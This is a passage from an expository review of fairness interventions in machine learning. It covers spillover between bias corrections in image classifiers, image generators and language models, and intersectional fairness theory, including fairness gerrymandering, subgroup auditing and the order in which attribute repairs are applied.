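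Muffin, the proposed solution, combines existing models because two models often fail on different images. For the groups with poor accuracy, exactly one of two models was right on about 16% of images. Muffin trains a small network to choose the answer when the models disagree, giving more weight to images that belong to disadvantaged groups on both attributes. An automated search picks the combination with the best ratio of accuracy to unfairness.

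With Muffin, the small model's unfairness score fell from 0.38 to 0.28 for age and from 0.54 to 0.43 for site, while accuracy rose from 76.2% to 81.8%. Part of this gain may come from adding a larger second model, since accuracy rose by less than one point when the starting model was already large. The unfairness score can also fall when one group loses accuracy. In a second collection of skin photos, Muffin lowered the score while raising accuracy for light and medium skin and reducing it for dark skin.

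### Image generators

A text-to-image model has no true label to predict, so fairness usually concerns who appears in the pictures. If "a photo of a musician" almost always produces a man, a correction might require half the pictures to show women. *Bias Connect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, BiasConnect, that estimates how such a correction would affect other characteristics.

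The tool compares an ordinary prompt with counterfactual prompts, which specify the characteristic to be corrected. For gender, these are "a photo of a male musician" and "a photo of a female musician". The researchers used 26 occupations and eight characteristics: gender, age, ethnicity, disability, body type, clothing, emotion and surroundings. They generated 48 images per prompt with each of five models. Another AI model then answered multiple-choice questions about each image, such as whether the person was young, middle-aged or old.

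To simulate a gender correction, the tool pools equal numbers of pictures from the male and female prompts and looks at the ages in the pool. It then calculates an Intersectional Sensitivity score:

IS_xy = w_y(before) − w_y(after correcting x)

Here w_y is the Wasserstein distance between the actual mix on characteristic y and a target mix, usually an even split between all categories. This distance is the smallest total, counted as probability moved times how far it moves, needed to turn one distribution into the other. A positive score means that correcting x also brings y closer to its target, and a negative score means that it moves y further away.

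Suppose a generator draws nine men for every woman when asked for a musician. Half of the men are young and half are old, but all of the women are young, so 55% of the musicians are young. If the generator instead draws equal numbers of men and women, 75% are young. On a scale from 0 (an even age split) to 1 (all one age group), the distance rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the score is −0.4. The age split within each gender has not changed, so the entire shift is a composition effect.

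In real models, increasing variety in one attribute can increase or reduce variety in another. Stable Diffusion 3.5 tended to draw informally dressed librarians as happy and formally dressed ones as serious, so varying their clothes also varied their emotions (a score of 0.31). It mostly drew South Asian athletes as men, so increasing ethnic variety among athletes reduced the share of women (−0.40). These scores come from *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, a later paper by the same team (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), which rescaled the distances to run from 0 to 1.

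The team also measured how often actual corrections cause harm. They applied ITI-GEN, an existing correction method, to Stable Diffusion 1.4 for one characteristic at a time across all 26 occupations. They found that 29.4% of the effects were negative. The papers do not report how many were positive, so the other 70.6% could include many cases with no change.

The 29.4% rate is much lower than the 57.5% average that Chen and colleagues found in tabular data, but the two are hard to compare. Image generators often start with extreme skews, such as drawing every nurse as a woman, and a random disturbance usually reduces such a skew. The 29.4% also includes negative scores of any size, and some of these are probably noise, because the share of women in a sample of 48 pictures typically varies by about seven points if the true share is half.

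The estimates are still useful for predicting spillover. In the later paper, the scores from counterfactual prompts had an average correlation of 0.65 with the effects of real ITI-GEN corrections. The first paper kept only pairs of characteristics with a strong statistical association and found an average correlation of 0.696, ranging from 0.40 for pharmacists to almost 1 for nurses. Mistakes in reading the images also affect the scores, which changed by 17.3% when the researchers deliberately changed 10% of the answers about the images. They expect the real error rate to be below 18%.

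The later paper uses the scores in a correction method called InterMit. A user lists the characteristics to diversify and gives each a weight. For every possible correction, InterMit multiplies its estimated effects by these weights, adds them up, and applies the correction with the highest total. It then generates new images and repeats the process until the weighted bias falls below a threshold. Suppose a user cares equally about age and clothing, and the estimated effects are these invented ones:

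| Possible correction | Effect on age | Effect on clothing | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| Clothing | 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ethnicity | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.30 |

InterMit would start with ethnicity, although the user did not ask for it. Similarly, in the first paper, increasing ethnic variety in pictures of salespeople was estimated to diversify clothing more than directly asking for varied clothes.

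On Stable Diffusion 1.4, InterMit left an average bias of 0.33 and needed 2.38 corrections per prompt, compared with 0.52 and 3.15 for ITI-GEN. This comparison does not show how much the spillover estimates helped, because InterMit made its corrections by rewriting prompts, while ITI-GEN uses a different technique designed for at most three characteristics. A fairer test would use the same technique in both cases and vary only the order of the corrections.

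The choice of target can also determine whether an effect counts as helpful. An even split for disability means equal numbers of people who are blind, use a wheelchair, wear a hearing aid or have none of these disabilities, which would make three quarters of workers disabled. When the researchers replaced the even split with the mix in 48 real photos of computer programmers, one score for clothing changed from +0.88 to −0.79. Most of the real programmers dressed informally, so more varied clothing was now further from the target.

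### Stereotype scores in language models

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four bias-reduction methods on ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They aimed each method at gender, race, religion or profession, then measured its effect on all four attributes.

Their test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence and three possible continuations. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbor, for instance, the stereotypical continuation is that he speaks no English, the anti-stereotypical one is that he went to college and teaches, and the unrelated one is about dogs' tails. The benchmark has three scores:

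- The language modeling score (LMS) is the percentage of examples in which the model gives at least one of the two relevant continuations a higher probability than the unrelated one. A perfect score is 100.
- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. A score of 50 means no overall preference.
- The combined score is ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

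A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 72. If an intervention reduces the SS to 55 but also reduces the LMS to 78, the ICAT falls to 70.2. The model is less stereotyped, but its combined score is lower because it is also less coherent.

Logit steering and activation patching both remove a bias direction from the hidden state, as in the example with two vectors. Logit steering does this at the second-to-last layer, and activation patching does it at the last five. A third method, BiasEdit, trains small networks to change some of the model's weights so that the model assigns equal probability to the stereotype and anti-stereotype. The fourth method adds an instruction to avoid the targeted bias.

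Combining ten models, four methods and four targets gave 160 experiments. The ICAT score for the target improved significantly in 20.6% of them. Each experiment also had three untargeted dimensions, and the ICAT score fell significantly in 31.5% of the resulting 480 checks for spillover. The paper does not report in how many of these checks it rose significantly.

These figures show that the interventions often did harm, but not that they usually reduced one bias by increasing another. The ICAT score for profession fell by an average of 3.16 points when the intervention targeted profession and 3.20 when it targeted race. If the harm came mainly from links between particular attributes, the effect on profession should depend on the target. The nearly identical losses suggest more general damage to the models, and the average LMS fell in seven of the ten. Chand and colleagues also plotted stereotype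 scores separately and found many cases in which the targeted score fell and an untargeted one rose, so some of the harm was a real increase in stereotyping.

The methods often failed to reduce even the stereotype scores they targeted. BiasEdit reduced the targeted score in 72.5% of runs, though this figure may be inflated because BiasEdit was trained on StereoSet examples. The instruction reduced it in 45% of runs, activation patching in 42.5%, and logit steering in 35%. An intervention that changed the score at random would reduce it about half the time.

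Religion had both the largest helpful and the largest harmful spillovers. Chand and colleagues suggest this is because Western texts discuss religion together with gender roles, ethnicity and jobs, which would entangle it with the other dimensions. They also mention a simpler explanation, the small sample size. StereoSet has only 78 religion examples in this test, against 976 for race, so a changed preference on one example moves the religion score by 1.3 points.

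Testing for entanglement requires looking inside the model. Shan and Mueller (2025) did this with Gemma-2-9B in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many separate features, few of which are active at once. They asked the model to match names with a race or gender, and professions with a race, gender or level of education. They then switched off selected features and repeated the tasks.

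Switching off the features with the most influence on the model's answers reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognizing names. For education, the same approach increased bias overall, and choosing features that were active when a particular education level appeared worked better. The model can therefore recognize gender and stereotype by gender through partly different features. This suggests that a more selective intervention could avoid some of the damage caused by removing a whole direction, but it does not show that race and gender are separate from each other.

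### Gender training and ambiguous questions

The StereoSet experiments edited or instructed already trained models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* tested further training of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Both the training and test questions came from BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. In one example, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good teacher. The ambiguous version gives no relevant information, so the correct answer is "Not answerable". In the clear version, the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so the correct answer is the man. Half of the questions for each attribute are ambiguous.

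The models trained on 3,847 gender questions, and the researchers tested them on other gender questions and on all the questions about other attributes. Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. Ambiguous questions gave a more mixed picture:

| Attribute and question type | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
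|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance, ambiguous | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |
| Physical appearance, clear | +25.1 | +20.3 | +8.8 |
| Sexual orientation, ambiguous | −0.2 | −5.6 | −2.1 |
| Sexual orientation, clear | +33.2 | +12.6 | +7.4 |
| Disability, ambiguous | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Disability, clear | +26.7 | +9.1 | +4.9 |
| Race, ambiguous | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Race, clear | +25.5 | +3.5 | +1.3 |

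The fall for physical appearance was statistically significant in all three models. The falls for sexual orientation and disability were significant only in Llama. Qwen's significance results warrant some caution because the paper's table for ambiguous questions includes a p-value of 1.611, and a p-value cannot exceed 1.

The harm varied greatly between models. Of the 788 ambiguous questions about physical appearance, Llama answered about 454 correctly before training and 341 afterward. Qwen's total fell by only about 19.

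The researchers connect the hidden losses to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the overall data reverses within the groups that make it up, but this is a simpler case of averaging. Llama lost 14.3 points on ambiguous questions about appearance and gained 20.3 on clear ones, so its overall gain of about 3 points hid the loss.

The pattern for appearance could be explained if training made the models choose a person more often instead of "Not answerable". That change would usually raise accuracy on clear questions and lower it on ambiguous ones, as in the table. Before training, all three models had their lowest accuracy on clear questions when the topic was physical appearance, which suggests that they were especially unlikely to choose a person on that topic. This explanation cannot account for all the results, because accuracy on race rose for both types of question.

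Accuracy also does not show whether the new errors were stereotyped. A model that wrongly picks the heavier person in half the cases and the thinner person in the other half is guessing without evidence, but it favors neither group. The results show that gender training made the models guess more often about people's appearance. Determining whether it made them more prejudiced would require counting how often they chose members of each group.

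The gains are uncertain too. The training and test questions had the same style and came from the same benchmark, BBQ, so the models may have learned how to answer its questions rather than how to be fair. Before training, Mistral often failed to answer in the required format, and training reduced these failures for every attribute.

### Evidence of helpful spillover

Two papers from 2026 found mostly helpful spillover. One of them, *Debias It Yourself*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to apply techniques against cognitive bias, using only examples about gender. Bias also fell on dimensions outside the training, and every technique tested had a helpful effect overall. This is the same Llama model that did worse on ambiguous questions about appearance after DPO training on gender, so the training method or the way of measuring bias probably matters.

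*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) corrected three small, older language models for gender and race, then tested them on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probability of a stereotyped sentence with that of a nearly identical sentence about another group. A score of 50 is neutral. Scores also shifted for socioeconomic status, nationality, religion and physical appearance, which the paper reports as improvements. The overall score fell from 60.48 to 51.86 for BERT and from 58.16 to 46.22 for TinyBERT, whose new score is closer to neutral but on the other side of 50. A slightly stronger correction could therefore have made the spillover to other attributes harmful.

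These results fit the vector example. If a model stores several stereotypes along overlapping directions with the same sign, weakening one will weaken the others. The outcome then depends on how far the correction goes and whether it damages the model's other abilities.

### Larger models and real decisions

None of these language experiments used a model with more than 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. Chand and colleagues found that the smaller models in their study generally lost more coherence, so interventions might do less general damage to larger ones. But their models had only 1 to 7 billion parameters, which is a weak basis for predicting the behavior of much larger models.

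Stereotype benchmarks measure preferences between sentences or answers to short puzzles, whereas a lender or employer needs to know who gets approved. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, came closer by asking models to screen job applicants. They changed the names on résumés to signal race and gender and compared how often the model recommended an interview. Instructions against bias worked well with simple prompts. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favoring Black over white candidates and women over men.

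One remedy changes the hidden state in open models, including Gemma-2 27B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. It moves each race or gender reading to the midpoint between the averages for the two groups, because removing the readings completely had left some models unable to give valid answers. This reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. For Gemma-2 and Mistral, scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point.

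This is encouraging evidence that one can reduce two biases together in a larger model's decisions, rather than just its stereotype scores, without much damage. The researchers did not measure spillover, because they corrected both attributes they tested. To measure it, they would have to correct gender alone and check interview rates by race, or correct both gender and race and check other attributes such as age and disability.

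## Why parity on each attribute can leave gaps between combined groups

Suppose a lender has 250 applicants in each of four groups and approves them at these rates:

| | Married | Single | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Women | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| All | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The lender has marginal parity, which means parity on each protected attribute taken separately, but its approval rate is 20 percentage points lower for married women than for married men or single women. Married women are an intersectional subgroup, or cell, meaning a group of people who share a combination of protected attributes. The approval rate is 20 points higher for married men than for single men and 20 points lower for married women than for single women, so the differences cancel in the totals. Both attributes would still show parity if the lender approved 80% of married men, 80% of single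 women, and nobody else.

A lender can detect spillover by comparing the marriage gap before and after an intervention, but it has not seen the gap between cells. That gap can exist without any intervention. It also doesn't require dependence, since sex and marriage are independent in this example. An intervention may even close both the sex gap and the marriage gap by opening a gap between cells.

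### How accuracy can produce the pattern

*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) gives an example in which the most accurate model with parity on each attribute has large gaps between combined groups. Each of three independent attributes is present in half the population. The favorable label applies to 60% of people with a given attribute and 40% of people without it.

| Characteristics a person has | Share of population | Favorable label | Favorable decisions, marginal parity | Favorable decisions, parity in every cell |
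|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/8 | 86.4% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| Two | 3/8 | 57.6% | 57.6% | 38.4% |
| One | 3/8 | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| None | 1/8 | 25.6% | 65.6% | 38.4% |

The example assumes a model that could otherwise predict every label correctly, so the model makes errors only where parity forces the decision rate away from the label rate. Its error rate is 10% under marginal parity and 14.8% under parity in every cell.

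The more accurate solution changes decisions only in the first and last rows. Rejecting one more person with all three characteristics narrows three gaps, whereas rejecting someone with two of them narrows two gaps and widens the third. As a result, the people most likely to have the favorable label end up 19.2 points behind the people least likely to have it. Other ways of dividing the changes between those two cells are equally accurate and leave the same gap. Maximizing accuracy under marginal parity is enough to create this gap, even if nobody intends it.

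### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering. In their example, half the population is black and half is white, half of each race is male, and a classifier gives the favorable outcome to every black man and every white woman but nobody else. The classifier has parity by race and by sex, but there is a gap of 100 percentage points between the combined groups that get the favorable outcome and those that don't.

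Their remedy is to require approximate parity across a large collection of groups. For demographic parity, every group g in the collection must satisfy

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1 | g) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ γ

The first factor is the group's share of the population, the second is how far its approval rate is from the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. In the lender's case, the product for each cell is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. For false positives, both rates are calculated only among people with the unfavorable label, and the first factor becomes the share of the population that is in the group and has that label.

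The developer has to choose which groups the collection includes. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 20 marginal groups and 1,024 cells. They produce 59,049 groups if a definition may leave some attributes out, as "married women of any age" does. The collection cannot include every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit it to groups that a simple rule can define, such as everyone for whom a weighted sum of protected attributes exceeds a cutoff.

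Weighting by size makes the score easier to estimate because random variation in a tiny group's approval rate barely affects it, but neither does real harm to that group. If a lender approves 40% of applicants overall and rejects everyone in a group that makes up 1% of them, the group's score is only 0.004, far lower than those of the cells above.

Molina and Loiseau criticize the weighting with a more extreme example. One group has 1% of the population and 990 groups have 0.1% each. At first, a classifier favors everyone in the largest group and half the people in every small group. It then switches to favoring everyone in 495 of the small groups and nobody in the other 495. The largest weighted score stays at 0.00495, although group membership now fully determines the decisions for the 99% of the population in small groups. The objection is strongest when an audit checks one group at a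 time. If a simple rule can separate the favored small groups from the rest, an audit that combines groups will find a very large gap.

### Auditing as a prediction problem

It is easy to check four cells but hard to check every group that a rule on 18 attributes can define. Kearns and colleagues showed that this kind of audit is equivalent to a standard learning problem, in which one tries to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone.

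In the lender's example, each applicant's score is their decision (1 or 0) minus the overall approval rate, so an approved applicant scores +0.6 and a rejected one −0.4. The sum of a group's scores divided by the 1,000 applicants equals the group's share of applicants multiplied by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. For married men, this is (125 × 0.6 − 125 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.025. Finding the most unfairly treated group therefore means finding the rule that best separates high scores from low ones, which ordinary learning algorithms are designed to do.

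Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can solve this learning problem on all data, even for simple rules such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. The same is true of auditing, because the two problems are equivalent. In practice, methods such as logistic regression often do well on learning problems that are hard in the worst case. But an audit that uses them can miss a group, so the largest gap it finds is a lower limit on the largest gap that exists.

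Training against such an audit is a game between a learner and an auditor. In each round, the learner picks the classifier that best balances accuracy against penalties for the unfair groups found so far, and the auditor looks for the group that the learner's classifiers treat most unfairly on average. The final model chooses at random among the learner's classifiers. If both players could solve their problems perfectly, play would converge on the most accurate model that satisfies the tolerance γ.

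### Marginal training compared with subgroup training

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) examined whether fairness gerrymandering occurs in real data when nobody designs it. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, they trained some linear classifiers to equalize false-positive rates on each attribute separately, and others to equalize them across all groups that a weighted sum of protected attributes can define. They then audited both kinds for subgroup unfairness.

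| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Subgroup unfairness after marginal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Much worse than with subgroup training |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Almost as low as with subgroup training |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | Much worse than with subgroup training |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Worse, and unrelated to marginal unfairness |

In three of the four datasets, reducing marginal unfairness also reduced subgroup unfairness, though not by as much as training for subgroups directly. In the fourth, the Student data on course performance, improving marginal fairness had no consistent effect on subgroups. Having few protected attributes does not make marginal training safe, because Adult has fewer than Law School and did much worse.

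The Communities and Crime dataset describes American communities, and the task is to predict which have high rates of violent crime. Without fairness constraints, the worst subgroup scored 0.026. This could mean a false-positive rate 26 percentage points from the average, for a group whose low-crime members are 10% of all communities. Subgroup training brought the score below 0.005, but the error rate rose from 12% to 16%.

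To check whether the auditor was missing anything, the researchers reduced the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and examined 400 groups one by one. At the start, 61% of these groups scored above 0.02. After 1,301 rounds of training, none scored above 0.0028. This suggests the auditor was reliable with two attributes, but the check did not test it with more.

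Two features of the experiments limit what they show about combined groups. First, the researchers measured all results on the training data, so some of the fairness may not carry over to new cases. Second, marginal training divided each numerical attribute at its average, while the auditor could divide it elsewhere. Some of the unfairness left after marginal training may therefore be between finer divisions of a single attribute, such as communities with a very high share of black residents, rather than between combinations of attributes.

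### When marginal gaps limit the gaps between cells

Molina and Loiseau asked when one can infer the gaps between cells from the marginal gaps. They measure unfairness by ratios, without weighting by size. For a decision y and two cells a and a′,

u(y, a, a′) = |log [P(Ŷ = y | A = a) / P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)]|

Intersectional unfairness, u*, is the largest value of u over both decisions and all pairs of cells. Marginal unfairness, u_k*, is the same measure for the groups of attribute k alone. For the four cells above, approvals give log(50/30) = 0.51 and rejections give log(70/50) = 0.34, so u* is 0.51, while both marginal values are zero. Ratios give more weight to differences between low rates; for example, approval rates of 1% and 4% differ by three points but give a value of 1.39.

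The paper proves that if the attributes are independent in the population, and also independent among people who receive the same decision, then

u* ≤ u_1* + u_2* + … + u_d*

The proof starts from Bayes' rule:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y) × P(A = a | Ŷ = y) / P(A = a)

Under the two independence conditions, both probabilities in the fraction split into one factor per attribute. Each attribute then multiplies the approval rate by its own factor, regardless of the person's other attributes. The ratio of approval rates between the best and worst cells is therefore the product of the ratios for each attribute, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

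For example, suppose a lender has 250 applicants for each combination of sex and marital status, and approves 40% overall, 48% of men, 32% of women, 44% of married people and 36% of single people. If the effects of sex and marital status multiply, it approves 0.4 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 52.8% of married men and 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 28.8% of single women. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these two rates is 0.61, the sum of 0.41 for sex and 0.20 for marital status.

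In this example, sex and marriage are independent among approved applicants but not quite among rejected ones. Married men are 19.7% of the rejected, compared with 20.2% under independence. With a yes-or-no decision, two independent attributes that both have approval gaps cannot be independent among both the approved and the rejected. The full theorem therefore applies to such decisions only when at most one attribute has a gap. Molina and Loiseau also give a version that considers only one decision, such as approval, and the example satisfies it.

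The four cells at the start of this section show why independence in the population is not enough for the theorem to apply. Each cell has 250 applicants, so sex and marital status are independent among all 1,000 applicants. Of the 400 approved applicants, half are men and half are married, so independence would make 25% of them married men. The actual share is 31.25% (125 applicants), and u* is 0.51 even though the marginal values add up to zero. Molina and Loiseau's counterexample has the same pattern, with rates of 75% and 25%.

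### A bound for dependent attributes

Real attributes rarely satisfy these conditions, so the paper also derives a bound that allows for dependence. It builds on total correlation, which extends the idea of dependence to any number of attributes:

C(A) = Σ_a P(a) log [P(a) / (P(a_1) × … × P(a_d))]

The logarithm compares a cell's actual share of the population with the share it would have if the attributes were independent. C(A) is the average of this logarithm over the population, and it is zero only when the attributes are independent. A conditional version makes the same comparison among people who received the same decision. For the lender's four cells, total correlation is zero in the population and 0.021 given the decision.

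The bound uses the standard deviations of these logarithms, σ in the population and σ_Y given the decision. They combine into one measure of distance from the independence conditions:

s* = (σ^(2/3) + σ_Y^(2/3))^(3/2)

The result is a statement about most pairs of people. Pick a decision at random, in proportion to how often it occurs, then pick two people who received it and compare the rates of that decision in their cells. With probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm of the ratio is no larger than

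ε = 2√2 × s* / √δ + max_y Σ_k [largest marginal value of u for attribute k and decision y]

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average. Allowing exceptions for a fraction δ of pairs keeps a few people in rare cells from determining the result.

The bound is very loose even for the four cells, where σ and the marginal sum are both zero and σ_Y is 0.203. With δ = 0.1, ε is 1.81, so the bound guarantees only that, for 90% of pairs, one rate is at most about six times the other. The largest ratio between any two cells is 1.67.

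The advantage of using s* is that its estimation error depends on the total number of records, not the number in each cell. Estimating u* directly requires records in every cell, because an empty cell has no approval rate. A common remedy is to add a small number to every count, but with few records the estimate depends mostly on the number added.

Molina and Loiseau also propose a more practical estimate, the marginal sum in the formula for ε. To improve it, they combine dependent attributes. Sex and marriage, for example, can become a single attribute with four values, so that the estimate includes any gap between those four cells. Their procedure starts with every attribute separate. At each step, it merges the two groups of attributes whose merger has the smallest s*, considering only mergers that leave enough data in every combination. It stops when no such merger remains. As the data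 grow, all the attributes eventually merge and the estimate approaches the true u*.

They tested these ideas on 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census, with a random forest that predicted poverty. They chose 12 sets of eight protected attributes and compared estimates from samples of 100 to 2,000 records with the values in the full data. The marginal sum was reasonably close to u* on average, and merging attributes improved it. The bound was much too high, and they call their bounds "not very effective".

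The test was also easier than many real audits. Even with almost 2.5 million records, some combinations of attributes had no records with one of the two predictions, so the researchers used only sets of attributes without this problem. The marginal sum did well only because the census model's marginal gaps reflected its gaps between cells. In synthetic data with ten attributes and random rates in each cell, the marginal sum was close to zero despite large differences between cells. It would also miss fairness gerrymandering unless the relevant attributes had been merged.

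### Parity in every cell

Conversely, if every cell has the same approval rate, every group made up of whole cells has that rate too, because a group's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its cells. Yang and colleagues prove this for overlapping groups in general, including when parity is only approximate. For example, if every cell is within three percentage points of the overall rate, then men, women, married people and single people are too. The same holds for equal opportunity.

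The guarantee weakens if the tolerance is weighted by size. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two attributes and ten people in each of four cells. The model favors nine people in each cell on one side of the first attribute and one person in each cell on the other side, so each cell's rate is 40 points from the average. Weighted by its share of the population, each cell scores 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which would pass a tolerance of 0.1. But the gap on the first attribute is 80 points, and each of its groups scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This does not contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, because each cell's unweighted distance from the average is still 40 points.

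### Sparse cells and sampling error

Parity in every cell of the training data guarantees marginal parity only in that data. With many protected attributes, most cells are tiny or empty. Kim and colleagues turned the 18 protected attributes in Communities and Crime into yes-or-no values, which gave 262,144 possible cells. Only 1,180 of them contained any of the 1,994 communities, and all but five of those held at most 1% of the data. The occupied cells averaged fewer than two communities each, far too few to estimate a cell's true rate with any confidence.

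Even 40 people are too few for a precise estimate. If a lender's true approval rate for a cell is 40%, the standard error of the observed rate is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 40) = 0.077

The observed rate will therefore usually be between 25% and 55%. For a marginal group of 500 people, the standard error is only 2.2 points. This has several consequences for an audit:

- Two cells of 40 people that both have a true rate of 40% will differ by ten points or more in about four samples out of ten.
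- If the true rates are 50% and 30%, as in the lender's table, the standard error of the difference is 10.7 points. A standard significance test at the 5% level would miss this 20-point gap slightly more than half the time.
- If 1,000 applicants fall into 25 cells of 40 and every cell has a true rate of 40%, the highest and lowest observed rates will still differ by about 30 points on average. An audit that reports only the largest gap would find serious unfairness where there is none.

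Correcting the model on such small cells adds another error. Suppose the lender chooses a score cutoff that approves exactly 16 of the 40 past applicants in a cell. Those applicants are a random sample, so the cutoff's true approval rate among all such applicants will typically be seven or eight points away from 40%. The next 40 applicants will also vary at random, so their approval rate will typically differ from 40% by about 11 points.

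Errors of this kind partly cancel when a marginal group contains many cells. The greater danger to marginal parity is a systematic difference in the cells that a developer leaves out because they are too small. Suppose 30% of women but no men belong to such cells. If the lender approves 40% of applicants in every cell it checks and 20% in the cells it ignores, it approves 40% of men and 34% of women.

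Kim and colleagues' results support both concerns. They compared an ordinary model with one trained for subgroup fairness and measured each cell's gap on test data. The gaps shrank consistently for large cells. For small cells, the changes varied widely and were centered on no improvement or on a worsening, even when training included very small cells. Removing the marginal groups from the training constraints could also make marginal fairness worse, despite parity across the remaining subgroups. A developer with many protected attributes therefore has to check both the marginal groups and any cells large enough to measure.

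## Methods that constrain several attributes at once

A lender that closes its sex gap and then its marriage gap may find that the sex gap has opened again. In case 1 of the spillover arithmetic, φ between sex and marriage is 0.2, and men and married people both start 12 points ahead. Suppose the lender closes each gap by raising everyone in the group that is behind by the same number of points:

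| Step | Sex gap (men minus women) | Marriage gap (married minus single) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Raise women by 0.12 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Raise single people by 0.096 | −0.0192 | 0 |
| Raise men by 0.0192 | 0 | 0.00384 |
| Raise single people by 0.00384 | −0.000768 | 0 |

Single people make up 60% of the women and 40% of the men, so raising their rate by 9.6 points raises women's rate by 5.76 points and men's by 3.84. This puts women 1.92 points ahead.

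In general, closing the marriage gap evenly changes the sex gap by −d′ × G_B, where d′ = P(B = 1 | A = 1) − P(B = 1 | A = 0). Since d × d′ = φ², each full round multiplies the remaining error by φ², which is 0.04 here. The error shrinks more slowly when dependence is strong. At φ = 0.9, each round removes only 19% of the remaining error, leaving 12% of the original after ten rounds. If the repairs also have selection effects, further rounds may not shrink the error.

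The lender could instead find both changes together. Let s be the increase for women and m the increase for single people:

s + 0.2m = 0.12

0.2s + m = 0.12

Both increases are 10 points, less than the 12-point gaps, because each increase also narrows the other gap. All four cells end at 50% only because sex and marriage each add a fixed amount to the approval rate in this case. The lender in the previous section had parity on both attributes but a 20-point gap between cells. For that lender, both equations would have zero on the right, so the method would change nothing.

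### Does the order of repairs matter?

Chen and colleagues argue that repairing attributes separately cannot preserve earlier repairs. For a different procedure, Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) state in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* that repairing attributes in turn leads to the same optimal result in any order.

The method of Hu and colleagues changes the scores of a finished model. Let F_a(x) be the share of group a with scores up to x, and let Q_a(u) be the score at rank u in that group. A person in group a with score x gets

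new score = Σ P(A = a′) × Q_a′(F_a(x)), summed over all groups a′

Each person keeps their rank within their own group and receives the average of the scores at that rank in every group, weighted by group size. Suppose men and women are equal in number, and the score at the 80th percentile is 0.7 for men and 0.6 for women. Everyone at the 80th percentile of their sex then gets 0.65. The disparate impact remover adjusts a model's features in a similar way, but uses the median instead of the weighted average.

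After the repair, all groups have the same distribution of scores, the Wasserstein barycenter of their original distributions. It minimizes the weighted average squared Wasserstein distance to those distributions, where the distance is now based on the square of how far each score moves. If the original scores were the best possible predictions, the repair achieves parity with the smallest possible increase in squared error.

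The claim about order rests on associativity. With the right weights, one can average three numbers by averaging two of them and then averaging the result with the third. The score at each rank of a barycenter is a weighted average, so barycenters of single scores have the same property.

The proof, in the paper's supplement, applies this to two attributes. With sex and marriage, it first repairs sex separately among married people and among single people, weighting men and women by their shares of that marital group. It then averages the married and single distributions, weighted by the size of each marital group. The total weight on a cell such as married men is

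P(man | married) × P(married) = P(man and married)

Starting with marriage gives the same weight. The proof therefore holds even when the attributes are dependent, but only if the first repair takes place within groups of the other attribute.

The formula in the main text omits that condition and ranks each person first among all men or all women, then among all married or all single people. The table below applies both versions to case 1, using the approval rates as average scores. It assumes that each repair shifts everyone in a group equally, which is nearly true if the scores in every cell follow a bell curve with the same spread and that spread is much larger than the gaps.

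| | Start | Whole groups, sex first | Whole groups, marriage first | Within groups, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married men | 0.50 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.40 |
| Single men | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.412 | 0.40 |
| Married women | 0.40 | 0.412 | 0.388 | 0.40 |
| Single women | 0.30 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.40 |

When repairs are applied to whole groups, the order of the repairs changes the final scores of single men and married women. Repairing for sex first leaves women 1.92 points ahead of men, while repairing for marital status first leaves single people 1.92 points ahead of married people.

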